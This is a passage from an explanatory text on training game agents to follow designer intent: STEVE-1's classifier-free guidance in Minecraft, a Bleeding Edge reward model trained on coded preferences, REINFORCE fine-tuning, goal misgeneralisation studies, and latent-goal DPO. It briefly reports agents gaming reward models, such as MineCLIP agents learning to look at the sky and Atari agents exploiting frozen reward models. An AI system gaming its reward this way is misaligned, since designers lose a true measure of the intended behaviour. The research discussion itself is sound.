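Even with a goal as input, the agent often ignored it and did what VPT would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training they removed the goal 10% of the time, so that the same network also learned to act without one. During play, the network calculates its raw scores for each action (logits) both with the goal and without it, and combines them:

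$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, z) - \lambda\, f(o)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent favours actions that the goal makes more likely. In terms of probabilities, the formula gives

$$p(a) \propto \pi(a \mid o, z)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, z)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose an agent facing a tree can only chop or walk on. It chops 5% of the time without a goal and 10% of the time with the goal "chop a tree", so even with the goal it usually walks on. With $\lambda = 3$ it chops 51% of the time, and with $\lambda = 6$ about 91%.

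In the experiments, performance was best with $\lambda$ between 5 and 7 and fell at higher values. At the best setting, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with $\lambda = 0$. Guidance requires no further training, but it can only amplify a difference that the network has already learned.

### What STEVE-1 could do

With a suitable text instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 4.9 times as much wood and 22 times as many seeds as VPT without instructions. It also collected 3.3 to 8.1 times as much as OpenAI's earlier version of VPT that took text instructions, in half the time. The average for each instruction comes from ten attempts of two and a half minutes each.

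Lifshitz and colleagues say that the agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, such as digging a hole, swimming or opening the inventory. They measured many of these by the distance between MineCLIP's vectors for the goal and for the agent's play, which is partly circular because the agent trained on the same vectors. They also watched videos of the agent attempting 11 of the tasks with clips as goals. It did eight of them most often when given the matching instruction. In the other three, it confused similar activities, for instance exploring when told to swim.

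Training cost about $60, the price of renting eight GPUs for 12 hours. That covers only about the last 1% of the computing, since OpenAI and Fan's team had already trained VPT and MineCLIP. An agent trained on the same data without VPT's weights could dig dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees.

STEVE-1 mostly failed at longer tasks. It almost never succeeded when told directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. When a person first gave it the goal of collecting the material and then switched to the final goal, it succeeded in 50% and 70% of attempts, respectively. Its goals in training were never more than ten seconds away, and allowing longer gaps made it worse at the tasks tested. *GROOT* (2023), which introduces a competing agent, also reports that STEVE-1 does well on simple tasks but struggles with requests such as "dig three down and fill one up". *CrafterDojo* (2025) recreated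 STEVE-1's method in the simpler game Crafter, where the agent alone succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1% of attempts at three long tasks. With a separate planner choosing its instructions, it succeeded in up to 44%, 46% and 7%.

### Sensitivity to wording

How somebody phrased a request made a large difference to the result:

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
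| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" | 26.7 |

The agent responds to the subject of the request, since asking for flowers produces almost no dirt. But unlike a person, it does better when a request for dirt is repeated five times. The longer prompt presumably gives a vector closer to those of videos full of digging, and finding such wording takes trial and error. Goals given as video clips often worked better than text.

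The agent can also follow video clips too loosely. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal and punch it, even if it isn't a cow. Lifshitz and colleagues note that this is useful when there is no cow nearby but harmful when there is one. They saw fewer such mistakes after training on more data.

### A score to optimise or an agent to instruct

MineCLIP mainly addresses intent in the sense of completing a task. A person names the task, the model scores the agent's progress, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on those scores. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, training ran for a million steps per task. The agent can in principle discover behaviour that no player recorded, but it can also learn to look at the sky because doing so earns reward.

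STEVE-1 addresses intent in the sense that it follows instructions during play. A user can change the request at any moment without retraining the agent. Because training doesn't maximise a reward, the agent has none to hack. But it can only achieve outcomes that appear in the recordings, in roughly the way the players did.

Neither MineCLIP nor STEVE-1 lets a designer specify that one way of doing a task is better than another. MineCLIP learned from whatever narrators talked about, and STEVE-1 treats a clumsy route to a tree and an efficient one as equally good examples of getting there. However, preferences are convenient to add to STEVE-1 because its behaviour depends on a single latent goal. Later researchers used preferences to adjust this goal without changing the rest of the agent.

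## A reward model from gameplay recordings in Bleeding Edge, 2024

In 2024 Jelley and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tried to train an agent to play a commercial console game the way a designer wants. They followed the full procedure developers use for language models, from behavior cloning to reinforcement learning. The reward model needed very little feedback, but all of it came from a program rather than people.

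In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, Jelley and colleagues argue for the general approach of training agents like language models, and call their experiment a proof of concept. That label is fair, because the task takes about ten seconds and has three possible outcomes.

### Three ways off an island

Bleeding Edge is an online game for two teams of four, released for the Xbox One in 2020. Each player picks one of 13 characters and controls a camera that follows the character. The experiment uses the Skygarden map, where each team starts on its own launch island. A player appears at one of four nearby points, crosses the island and runs onto one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the player to the main island. The left, middle and right jumppads lead to different places, so players may choose one based on where their opponents are.

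The researchers wanted an agent that always takes the same jumppad, the left one in some experiments and the right one in others. Players in the recordings take all three jumppads, so an agent trained to imitate them does too.

The preference for going left is artificial, since a player who went left every time in a real match, wherever the opponents were, would probably be a poor teammate. It is useful for research because a program can check whether the agent did what was intended, which here means reaching the chosen jumppad, preferably quickly.

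### The base agent

The game's servers had saved matches as replay files, partly so that players could watch them later. These files include every player's controller input, so the team did not need to infer actions from video. Players had accepted the recording in the licence agreement when they first logged in, and the researchers removed the players' Xbox user IDs. The data, which was not filtered for skill, covers 9,875 hours of individual play from 8,788 matches between September 2020 and October 2022.

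The policy is a 103-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives a 128 by 128 pixel image ten times a second and can use the latest 32 images, about three seconds of play. It can press any combination of 12 buttons, and it sets each of the two axes of each joystick to one of 11 positions. Training took about four days on eight GPUs.

Jelley and colleagues ran the base agent 1,000 times from the starting points. It reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts, most often the middle one, which people also favoured. An agent taking random actions never reached a jumppad.

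A success rate of 56% is low for a ten-second run that people make at the start of every match. This is probably partly because the agent was out of distribution from the first frame. It always played the character Ninja, while the recordings showed all 13 characters in many outfits. It also began with no earlier images in its memory, whereas a recorded player's run follows an animation of the character appearing. Some of the failures may also have been runs in the right direction that were too slow for the time limit. Attempts run in the same way for the reward model lasted at most 100 steps, or ten seconds, which is roughly what the paper says an optimal agent needs.

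### Fine-tuning on 300 recordings

For supervised fine-tuning, the team selected 300 successful runs from the same recordings, 100 for each jumppad. All of them featured Ninja and ended when the player reached the jumppad. Each run lasted about ten seconds, for a total of less than an hour of play. After further cloning on these runs, the agent reached a jumppad in 89% of attempts and divided its choices more evenly among the three.

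To test whether the 9,875 hours of general play had helped, the researchers also trained the same network from scratch on the 300 runs alone.

| Agent | Attempts that reached any jumppad |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% |
| Base agent | 56% |
| Trained only on the 300 selected runs | About 80% |
| Base agent after fine-tuning on the 300 runs | 89% |

Training on less than an hour of well-chosen play improved performance on this task more than training on a year of general play. The selected runs had the right character, the right part of the match and a successful ending, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. Adding general play cut the failure rate from about 20% to about 10% and kept the agent's behaviour more varied. A third of the training runs for the agent trained from scratch went to the left jumppad, but it reached that jumppad in less than 10% of attempts.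 The fine-tuned base agent did so in over 30%.

Smaller networks with 4 million and 25 million parameters, also trained from scratch on the 300 runs, failed more often than the full-sized one. The researchers did not try a larger network because it would have run more slowly and so slowed reinforcement learning.

Videos on the project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues), suggest how general play can help when an agent leaves the usual route. The fine-tuned base agent misses a jumppad, hits the wall behind it, turns round and runs onto the jumppad. An agent trained from scratch on the 300 runs keeps running into the wall. Nobody misses the jumppad in those runs, so the agent's training data contains no close-up views of the wall, and the most common action in that data is moving forward. The general recordings presumably include many players who bump into walls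 and turn round.

Ross and colleagues' kart had the same problem, but here old recordings supplied the missing recoveries, without an expert available to answer questions. Jelley and colleagues call the example anecdotal, and in a workshop version of the paper they describe it as something they saw one agent do. The difference in failure rates, measured over 1,000 attempts per agent, is better evidence.

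The 300 runs gave no indication of which jumppad the designer wanted, because the team deliberately included 100 runs for each. A designer who wanted the left jumppad could have fine-tuned the agent on only the 100 runs that go left, but the 2024 paper doesn't include such an agent for comparison. The paper's reason for using preferences is that clean recordings of the desired behaviour may be too scarce. That is plausible for many behaviours, but not for going left, which had 100 recordings.

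### Preferences from a written rule

The team next recorded 2,400 rollouts of the fine-tuned agent, 1,000 for training the reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A program compared the rollouts using a fixed rule. Rollouts that reached the target jumppad ranked above those that reached another jumppad, and those that reached none ranked last. If two rollouts had the same outcome, the shorter one ranked higher.

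Because the program could compare any two attempts at no cost, the researchers used every possible pair. With $n$ attempts there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, or slightly fewer usable ones if some attempts tie. Fifteen attempts give 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 comparisons, and 1,000 attempts give 499,500. So when the paper reports a result for 100 comparisons, the reward model had learned from only about 15 attempts. Its largest training set has nearly 5,000 times as many comparisons but only 67 times as many attempts.

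Fifteen attempts are few enough for chance to matter. If the agent fails 11% of the time, about one in six sets of 15 attempts contains no failures, and the reward model has to score failures without having been trained on any.

### Reusing the agent's features

The reward model is built on the fine-tuned agent, whose transformer produces 1,024 numbers, called features, for each image in an attempt. The agent normally uses these features to choose buttons, and they can reflect anything in the last 32 images that helped it predict what a player would do. A small network reduces the 1,024 features at each step to three numbers, and a second network turns the three numbers from all 100 steps into one score for the attempt. If an attempt ended early, black images fill the remaining steps.

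Training updates only the two small networks, which total roughly 340,000 parameters, and leaves the agent's 103 million parameters fixed. Copied weights had made training unstable in Atari, but here they are frozen.

Jelley and colleagues trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss and found that the scores of the best and worst attempts grew too large. The loss encourages this when the labels never contradict each other, because widening the gap between the better and worse attempts always lowers it. The loss is about 0.05 when the better attempt is 3 points ahead and about 0.002 when it is 6 points ahead. The researchers countered this with L2 regularisation, which penalises large squared values, usually those of the network's weights.

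After training they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde r(\tau) = \frac{r(\tau) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the training attempts. If the lowest were −4 and the highest 6, a score of 1 would be rescaled to 0.5. Rescaling leaves the order of the attempts unchanged, but the size of the scores matters later because reinforcement learning multiplies its updates by them. The paper calls rescaling crucial and often overlooked.

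When trained on about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the rule on over 90% of test pairs. Training on about 500,000 comparisons raised agreement to practically all test pairs, whether the preferred jumppad was on the left or the right.

As a baseline, the team built a second reward model without the agent's features. It multiplied each image's pixels by fixed random numbers to get 512 values, then passed these to the same kind of small networks. This model was less accurate than the first at every number of comparisons, and its results varied a lot.

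Features learned by imitating play therefore also helped to judge it. But the random-feature model is a weak baseline. It uses untrained features of single images, while the agent's features cover three seconds and come from 9,875 hours of training. A fairer test would have included a general-purpose image network, or a network trained from scratch on the preferences with pixels as input. Without those comparisons, the experiment shows that a trained network is a good starting point for a reward model, but not that imitating players is the best way to train that network.

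### How good is 90%?

A reward model could do much better than the 50% accuracy of guessing without being able to tell the jumppads apart. It could infer how long an attempt lasted from the black images at the end, and the rule favours short attempts.

A model that always picks the shorter attempt would be right about 82% of the time under a few assumptions. The first is that 30% of attempts reach the wanted jumppad, 59% reach another one and 11% fail, which is close to what the fine-tuned agent did. The others are that every failed attempt runs until the time limit and that the wanted jumppad is no quicker or slower to reach than the others. The model is then right whenever only one attempt fails. It is also right whenever both attempts have the same outcome, because the rule then prefers the shorter one. It has to guess only when one attempt reaches the wanted jumppad and the other reaches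 a different one. Such pairs make up 2 × 0.30 × 0.59, or about 35% of the total, and the model gets half of them right.

An accuracy of 90% is better than that, but by less than it first appears. If all the mistakes were in the 35% of pairs that depend on the designer's choice of jumppad, the model would get 28% of those pairs wrong. The paper doesn't report accuracy for these pairs separately. This omission matters little for the largest training set, where the model made almost no mistakes.

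A second limit, which applies even to that model, is that the test attempts came from the same agent as the training attempts. Only 1% of that agent's successful runs to the right jumppad began at the two starting points on the right-hand side of the island. If about 30% of the 1,400 test attempts reached the right jumppad, only around four of those runs started at either point. A perfect test score is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model would judge such runs, which reinforcement learning would later have to encourage.

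### A reward model that chose the worse attempt

Strangely, more training data made the random-feature model worse for the right jumppad, where its accuracy fell to about 20%.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that the agent's uneven behaviour could be the reason. Of the successful runs to the right jumppad, 84% began at the bottom-left starting point. The model may have learned to favour short attempts from that point instead of attempts that end at the right jumppad. The model built on the agent's features was trained on the same data but did not make this mistake, which would fit the idea that good features help a reward model learn what a preference is really based on.

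This explanation doesn't account for the 20% accuracy. The model chose the worse attempt in four pairs out of five, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 80% of the time. A preference for short attempts should have helped, since by the estimate above it gives about 82% on its own. A preference for the bottom-left starting point should also have helped, because most attempts that began there must have gone right, and the test attempts had the same imbalance. A preference for long attempts would give a figure close to 20%, but it is unclear why a model would learn that from hundreds of thousands of correct labels. A failure in training or a mistake in the code can't be ruled out. The result is too puzzling to be strong evidence in favour of the agent's features.

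The shortcut the researchers describe is still a risk for other reward models. When nearly all the good examples share a starting point, a reward model can score well on tests by recognising that starting point. Such a model would be nearly useless for training, because the agent can't choose where it starts and would get much the same reward wherever it went.

### How much a person can say by ranking

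The paper estimates that labelling 100 comparisons would take a person less than an hour. That is reasonable, since watching 100 separate pairs of ten-second attempts takes about 33 minutes. The 105 comparisons in the experiment came from 15 attempts, which take two and a half minutes to watch. A person could rank the 15 attempts, and a program could work out every comparison from the ranking.

Jelley and colleagues recommend something similar for future work with human designers. Language model developers already ask people to judge several answers at once, and people compared four to nine at a time for InstructGPT. Jelley and colleagues estimate that ranking five attempts yields 2 bits of information per attempt watched, while comparing two yields 0.5 bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Five attempts form ten pairs, so ranking them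 gives ten answers, or 2 per attempt.

This counts too much, because the ten answers are not independent. Once a person has said that A is better than B and B is better than C, it follows that A is better than C. Five attempts can be in 5! = 120 different orders, so a ranking contains at most

$$\frac{\log_2(5!)}{5} = \frac{6.91}{5} \approx 1.4$$

bits per attempt. Ranking five is therefore up to 2.8 times as informative as comparing two, instead of four times. The overcount grows with the size of the group. The 105 comparisons among 15 attempts contain at most 40 bits, and the 499,500 among 1,000 attempts contain about 8,500.

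For the jumppad task, a person could label each attempt "wanted jumppad", "other jumppad" or "none" instead of ranking attempts. With the proportions used above, labelling gives about 1.3 bits per attempt, almost as much as ranking five at a time, and is much easier. Rankings and comparisons are more useful when a designer can see that one attempt is better but has no list of categories to sort attempts into.

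### What a human designer would do differently

Jelley and colleagues used a coded rule to study the number of preferences without the complications of human judgement. They say a designer would usually have to give real feedback, which could make the labels noisy.

Many of the rule's labels would be hard for a person to give. With the same proportions as before, both attempts reach the wanted jumppad, or both reach another one, in about 44% of pairs, and the label then depends only on the attempts' lengths. The agent acts ten times a second, so a difference of a tenth of a second can determine the label. A person watching both videos would see no difference and would call a draw or pick one at random. The 2022 Minecraft judges called many draws, even though the agents they watched often behaved very differently.

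The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, about preference data for language models, lists other ways in which people differ from a rule like this. Their preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular in complicated cases, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They also involve several qualities, which a reward model must reduce to one number. The Bleeding Edge rule never changes, always ranks consistently, and depends only on the destination and the time. An accuracy of over 90% after 15 attempts is therefore a best case, and a designer who also cared about how natural the run looked would probably need to judge many more.

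The experiment also did not have to deal with conflicting preferences. In the workshop version, Jelley and colleagues note that the source of the preferences matters for understanding bias in the agent. One designer might want the agent to take the quickest route, while another might want it to wander a little, like a beginner. Training a reward model on both designers' labels would produce a compromise that neither had asked for.

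A more basic problem is that the program can already detect which jumppad the agent reached and measure how long it took, so it could reward the agent directly and without errors. The experiment is useful to a designer only if its results also hold for preferences that nobody can put into code, and it did not test any of those.

Recorded play can supply preferences without a rule or a designer. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* describes a reward model that learns from pairs of clips from agents' attempts and people's recordings, and is meant to make game agents play more like people. This reward model wouldn't have solved the jumppad problem, because the people in the recordings used all three jumppads.

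## Reinforcement learning on the Bleeding Edge reward model, 2024

After supervised fine-tuning on 300 recorded runs, the Bleeding Edge agent reached a jumppad in 89% of attempts, but it still used all three. Jelley and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores to train it to take only the one the designer wanted. The agent learned to go left within about a day of play. The same training mostly failed to teach it to go right, which looks equally easy, until the researchers added another round of cloning.

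### One score for each attempt

In each round of training, the agent plays 16 attempts of up to ten seconds. The reward model gives every attempt a single score on its scale from 0 to 1. REINFORCE then adjusts the policy by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots)\right]$$

where $\tilde r(\tau)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The method is undiscounted, which means that the score counts as much for the first action as for the last. A wrong turn in a successful run gets the same encouragement as the final step onto the jumppad, and it takes many attempts to average this out.

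Because the scores run from 0 to 1, training never directly discourages a bad attempt. Bad attempts still become rarer, because training reinforces better attempts more strongly and probabilities must add up to 1. Roughly speaking, a behaviour becomes more common if it scores above the agent's average from the same starting point.

Jelley and colleagues chose REINFORCE over PPO because they saw no need to judge each action separately when an attempt is scored only at the end. They also cite a finding from language model research that PPO's limit on policy changes rarely takes effect, because the policy starts close to its final form.

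Training changes only the small network that turns the transformer's features into button presses and joystick positions. Jelley and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty but found they didn't need it, probably because changing so little of the network already keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour. VPT had needed the penalty in Minecraft to preserve skills that earned nothing until later in training, but a ten-second run has no such later stage. The researchers measured only which jumppad the agent reached, so they would not have noticed if training had damaged its play in the rest of the match.

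A full training run took 9,600 attempts and 600 updates. At ten seconds each, that is about 27 hours of real-time play.

### Success on the left

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned agent went left in just over 30% of attempts. Jelley and colleagues trained it with several reward models, which had learned from between 100 and 500,000 comparisons. With each reward model, the agent learned to reach the left jumppad consistently, though it needed most of the 600 updates. More accurate reward models generally gave better results, but even the one trained on 100 comparisons, drawn from about 15 attempts, was good enough.

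The researchers measured success by the jumppad the agent reached, not by the reward model's score, so reward hacking can't explain the improvement. In three Atari games, agents trained on a frozen reward model had learned to exploit it. The Bleeding Edge reward models also stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, but this task offers fewer ways to exploit them. For example, an attempt ends early only when the agent reaches a jumppad, so an agent can't exploit a preference for short attempts by standing still. The agent also began with the behaviour the reward model had trained on.

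### Why the right jumppad was harder

After a day of the same training, the agent reached the right jumppad in only about 40% of attempts. Jelley and colleagues found a likely cause in the fine-tuned agent's earlier attempts. Those that ended at the left jumppad had begun fairly evenly at all four starting points, but only 1% of those that ended at the right jumppad had begun at the two points on the right-hand side of the island.

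That 1% is a share of the successes, not the agent's success rate from the right-hand side, which was probably lower. Suppose the agent makes 2,500 attempts, 625 from each starting point, and reaches the right jumppad in 700 of them (28%). In the paper, 84% of such successes began at the bottom-left starting point and 1% on the right-hand side, which leaves 15% for the other left-hand point.

| Starting point | Attempts | Reached the right jumppad | Success rate |
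|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 625 | 588 | 94% |
| Other left-hand point | 625 | 105 | 17% |
| Both right-hand points | 1,250 | 7 | 0.6% |

About eight of the 16 attempts in each round begin on the right-hand side. At a success rate of 0.6%, one of them reaches the right jumppad about once in 22 rounds. If the agent's behaviour never changed, the whole training run would produce about 27 successes from the right and nearly 2,700 from the left.

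A simplified calculation shows how much this slows learning. Let the agent choose between heading for the wanted jumppad, with probability $p$, and doing something else, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. The average push that REINFORCE gives to the log-odds of the wanted choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is then proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

When $p$ is 17%, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.14. When $p$ is 0.56%, it is about 0.0056, or 25 times smaller, so the agent learns most slowly where it most needs to change.

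The ranking of outcomes could make this worse. The coded rule ranks reaching the wrong jumppad above reaching none, so the reward model presumably gives runs to the wrong jumppad a middling score. Where the agent almost never goes right, that score is above average, so training would reinforce going the wrong way. A designer could avoid this by ranking all outcomes except reaching the correct jumppad equally, but an agent that often fails would then get less help learning to reach any jumppad.

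An agent that always went right when it started on the left, and never when it started on the right, would succeed in half of its attempts. The observed 40% is consistent with an agent that learned little from starts on the right, but the paper doesn't break the result down by starting point.

### Training from the more varied base agent

To test this explanation, Jelley and colleagues used the same reward models to train the base agent, which had not trained on the 300 selected runs. Before this training, the base agent reached the left and right jumppads less often than the fine-tuned agent, but by more varied routes. With the reward models, its results on the two sides were much more alike, with the left slightly ahead, but it learned more slowly than the fine-tuned agent and finished with a lower success rate.

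This supports the explanation, but the reward models may also have contributed to the lower success. They had trained only on the fine-tuned agent's attempts, so they may have misjudged the base agent's more roundabout runs. The researchers had chosen 100 runs for each jumppad but do not report balancing them by starting point. A better test would use the same procedure with 300 runs split evenly among the 12 combinations of starting point and jumppad, 25 for each, provided the recordings contained enough of them.

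Another experiment used agents trained from scratch on the 300 runs, each with a reward model trained on its own attempts. The fine-tuned base agent learned to go left significantly better than the from-scratch agent of the same size, but learned to go right less well. Jelley and colleagues attribute the second result to the fine-tuned agent's lack of variety. By another measure, though, the from-scratch agent was less varied, since it went left in under 10% of attempts. Variety in general may therefore matter less than whether the agent sometimes does what the designer wants from each starting point. The researchers warn that these results varied a lot, so they are weak evidence on their own.

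### Preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning uses behaviour cloning to train the agent on its own attempts that the reward model scores highest. Jelley and colleagues scored the attempts they had used to train the reward model, kept the top 20% and trained the agent to imitate them, again changing only the small network after the transformer. This took less than an hour on four GPUs and needed no new labels or play. They then ran reinforcement learning as before. They compare preference fine-tuning to a single round of Reinforced Self-Training, which trains a language model on its own best answers.

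The extra step improved results with every reward model on the left, and raised success from partial to nearly full on the right. Cloning alone moved the agent only part of the way towards the chosen jumppad. With reinforcement learning added after cloning, the agent reached the jumppad in nearly 100% of attempts on either side, using the same amount of play as before.

It isn't obvious why this worked on the right. The largest reward model had trained on 1,000 attempts, so the top 20% is 200 attempts. If about 280 of the 1,000 reached the right jumppad, an accurate reward model would have selected only those runs, but only about two of the 200 would have started on the right-hand side, leaving the agent with almost no examples of the route it most needed to learn. The cloning probably made the agent more likely to head for the right jumppad in general, including from places where it had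 rarely done so, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to build on. Jelley and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they don't report how often the agent succeeded from each starting point after cloning.

The nearly perfect final results came from reward models trained on about 500,000 comparisons, or 1,000 attempts, so they don't show that 15 labelled attempts would be enough on both sides. The top 20% of 15 attempts is only three, which is very little to clone.

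The 20% cutoff also suited this task because the agent already took the wanted jumppad more than 20% of the time. If only 2% of attempts had shown the wanted behaviour, nine out of ten selected attempts would have shown something else, and the agent would have learned to imitate those too. A designer who wants a rare behaviour would need a stricter cutoff and many more attempts.

The experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. After training the agent to clone its best attempts, the researchers could have had it play again, then scored the new attempts and cloned the best of those. Jelley and colleagues suggest repeating this process in future work. It would still require running the game, but several rounds of 1,000 attempts might add up to fewer than the 9,600 used for reinforcement learning.

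### Higher success, less variety

Supervised fine-tuning made the agent much better at reaching jumppads and made its attempts more useful to compare, since fewer failed. But the agent then made almost no runs from the right-hand side to the right jumppad, and reinforcement learning later needed those runs. In the workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues observe that the agent becomes more specialised with every stage of training. This usually makes learning more efficient, but it can make the agent less general and more brittle.

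Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely actions more common, can make the agent's behaviour more varied. Jelley and colleagues considered this when collecting attempts for the reward model, but decided that the behaviour was already varied enough. It was for comparing attempts, but not for learning to go right. It would be sensible to count how often the agent shows the wanted behaviour from each starting point before beginning reinforcement learning, since the overall rate can be nearly 30% even when the rate is close to zero from half of the starting positions.

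### Should developers train agents like language models?

In a December 2025 revision written as a position paper, Jelley and colleagues argue that developers should train game agents and other decision-making agents the way they train language models. They write that reinforcement learning needs a carefully designed reward and is hard to scale to robust agents that can handle new tasks. Language models gained broad abilities from large-scale pre-training followed by alignment, so the same approach might work for agents.

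The Bleeding Edge results support the order of the stages. Pre-training on general play made the agent more reliable after fine-tuning, fine-tuning gave it more successes to learn from, and reinforcement learning made it choose one jumppad. But the results provide very little evidence about new tasks. Every test used the same character and four nearby starting points on one map, and the run takes about ten seconds. The pre-training also covered only one game, whereas a language model learns from text on a wide range of subjects.

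The results also don't show that preferences work better than a coded reward. The largest reward model agreed with the written rule almost perfectly, so training on its scores was close to training on the rule. The 2024 paper omits the obvious comparison with an agent that starts from the same fine-tuned policy and earns its reward directly from the rule. VPT had already shown that a cloned agent can learn well from a coded reward, which is evidence for pre-training but not for preferences. DeepMind's Playhouse experiments are better evidence for preferences, because people both supplied the judgements and decided whether the final agent had done what they asked.

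Longer tasks would take far more machine time. On a single machine, 9,600 attempts at a ten-minute task would take 1,600 hours, or about 67 days. Each score would also have to cover 6,000 decisions instead of 100, so the agent would probably need more attempts. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that training could become impractical for complex behaviours, and that their method depends on a large collection of recordings from the same game. A studio with an unreleased game has no such collection. They suggest starting from an agent trained on similar games, but did not test this.

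The work convincingly demonstrates that the whole procedure can run on a commercial console game with only the screen images as input, but it is much weaker evidence that developers should train agents this way in general.

### Did the agent learn the goal or something that goes with it?

An agent that always reaches the left jumppad may have learned to look for it, to run towards the scenery behind it, or to follow a fixed route from each starting point. All three lead to the same place on this island, so the success rate can't distinguish between them. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Testing the agent on the other team's launch island would have been an easy first check, and moving the jumppads would have been a better one, but Jelley and colleagues report neither.

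In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training shapes an agent's goals in a much simpler setting. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another, with 3 million steps per stage.

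For the test, Brown and Young placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape absent from training. Each agent made 100 attempts with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that the agents had trained with only one object in the maze. Brown and Young scored each object with a formula equivalent to Bradley–Terry. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had left out of the calculation. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour.

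After the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young propose a model that accounts for these patterns. Each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed total. Here is a simplified version, in which every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at 0 and the total is 4:

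| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When training on the ring begins, red already supplies 2 of the 4 points. Training adds the other 2, split equally between red and ring, and leaves the value of the cross unchanged. When both objects are in the maze and the agent reaches one of them, the model predicts that the agent will reach the red cross about 73% of the time, although the agent was last trained on the red ring.

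In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and the agent can confuse similar ones. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two stages well. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

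The Bleeding Edge agent also trained in stages. It first imitated players who most often took the middle jumppad, then trained on runs to all three, and finally learned to take just one. If its earlier habits persisted in the same way, an agent trained to go left might return to the middle jumppad on an unfamiliar island. This is only an analogy, because Brown and Young's agents saw the whole maze from above and had four possible moves, while the Bleeding Edge agent saw a 3D world from behind its character. Brown and Young's agents also learned entirely by reinforcement learning with an exact reward, without imitating people. Most of the Bleeding Edge agent's network stayed fixed during the final stage. Brown and Young's study covers one type of network, with one training run for each sequence of goals.

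Memorisation is more of a concern in Bleeding Edge than in the mazes. The jumppads never moved, so an agent could succeed by memorising a route from each starting point. Brown and Young ruled this out in their mazes by generating a new maze for each attempt and putting the object in a random place. A memorised route is enough while the agent plays as Ninja on the same island, but it could fail as soon as a designer changes the map.

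## Preference training without a reward model in Minecraft, 2024–2026

The Bleeding Edge agent needed a separate reward model and 9,600 reinforcement learning attempts to take the jumppad its designer wanted. DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, avoids both. *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO for two Minecraft agents, GROOT and STEVE-1. The method, Preference Goal Tuning, adjusts only the agent's latent goal, not its network. It improved results on most of the tasks tested, though usually by much less than the headline averages suggest. People supplied the preference judgements for only one task.

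### From answers to trajectories

DPO compares how probable an answer is under the new policy with how probable it was under a reference policy. The probability of a trajectory also depends on the game. For an agent with latent goal $g$ it is

$$p(\tau \mid g) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $P$ is the probability that the game moves to the next situation. Nobody can write down $P$ for Minecraft, but DPO doesn't need it. A new goal changes what the agent does, not how the game responds, so $p(s_0)$ and every $P$ are the same under both goals and cancel:

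$$\log\frac{p(\tau \mid g)}{p(\tau \mid g_{\mathrm{ref}})} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Each step contributes one log-ratio, which is positive if the new goal makes the agent's action more likely. With $\tau^w$ as the better trajectory and $\tau^l$ as the worse one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g)}{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g_{\mathrm{ref}})} - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g)}{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)\right]$$

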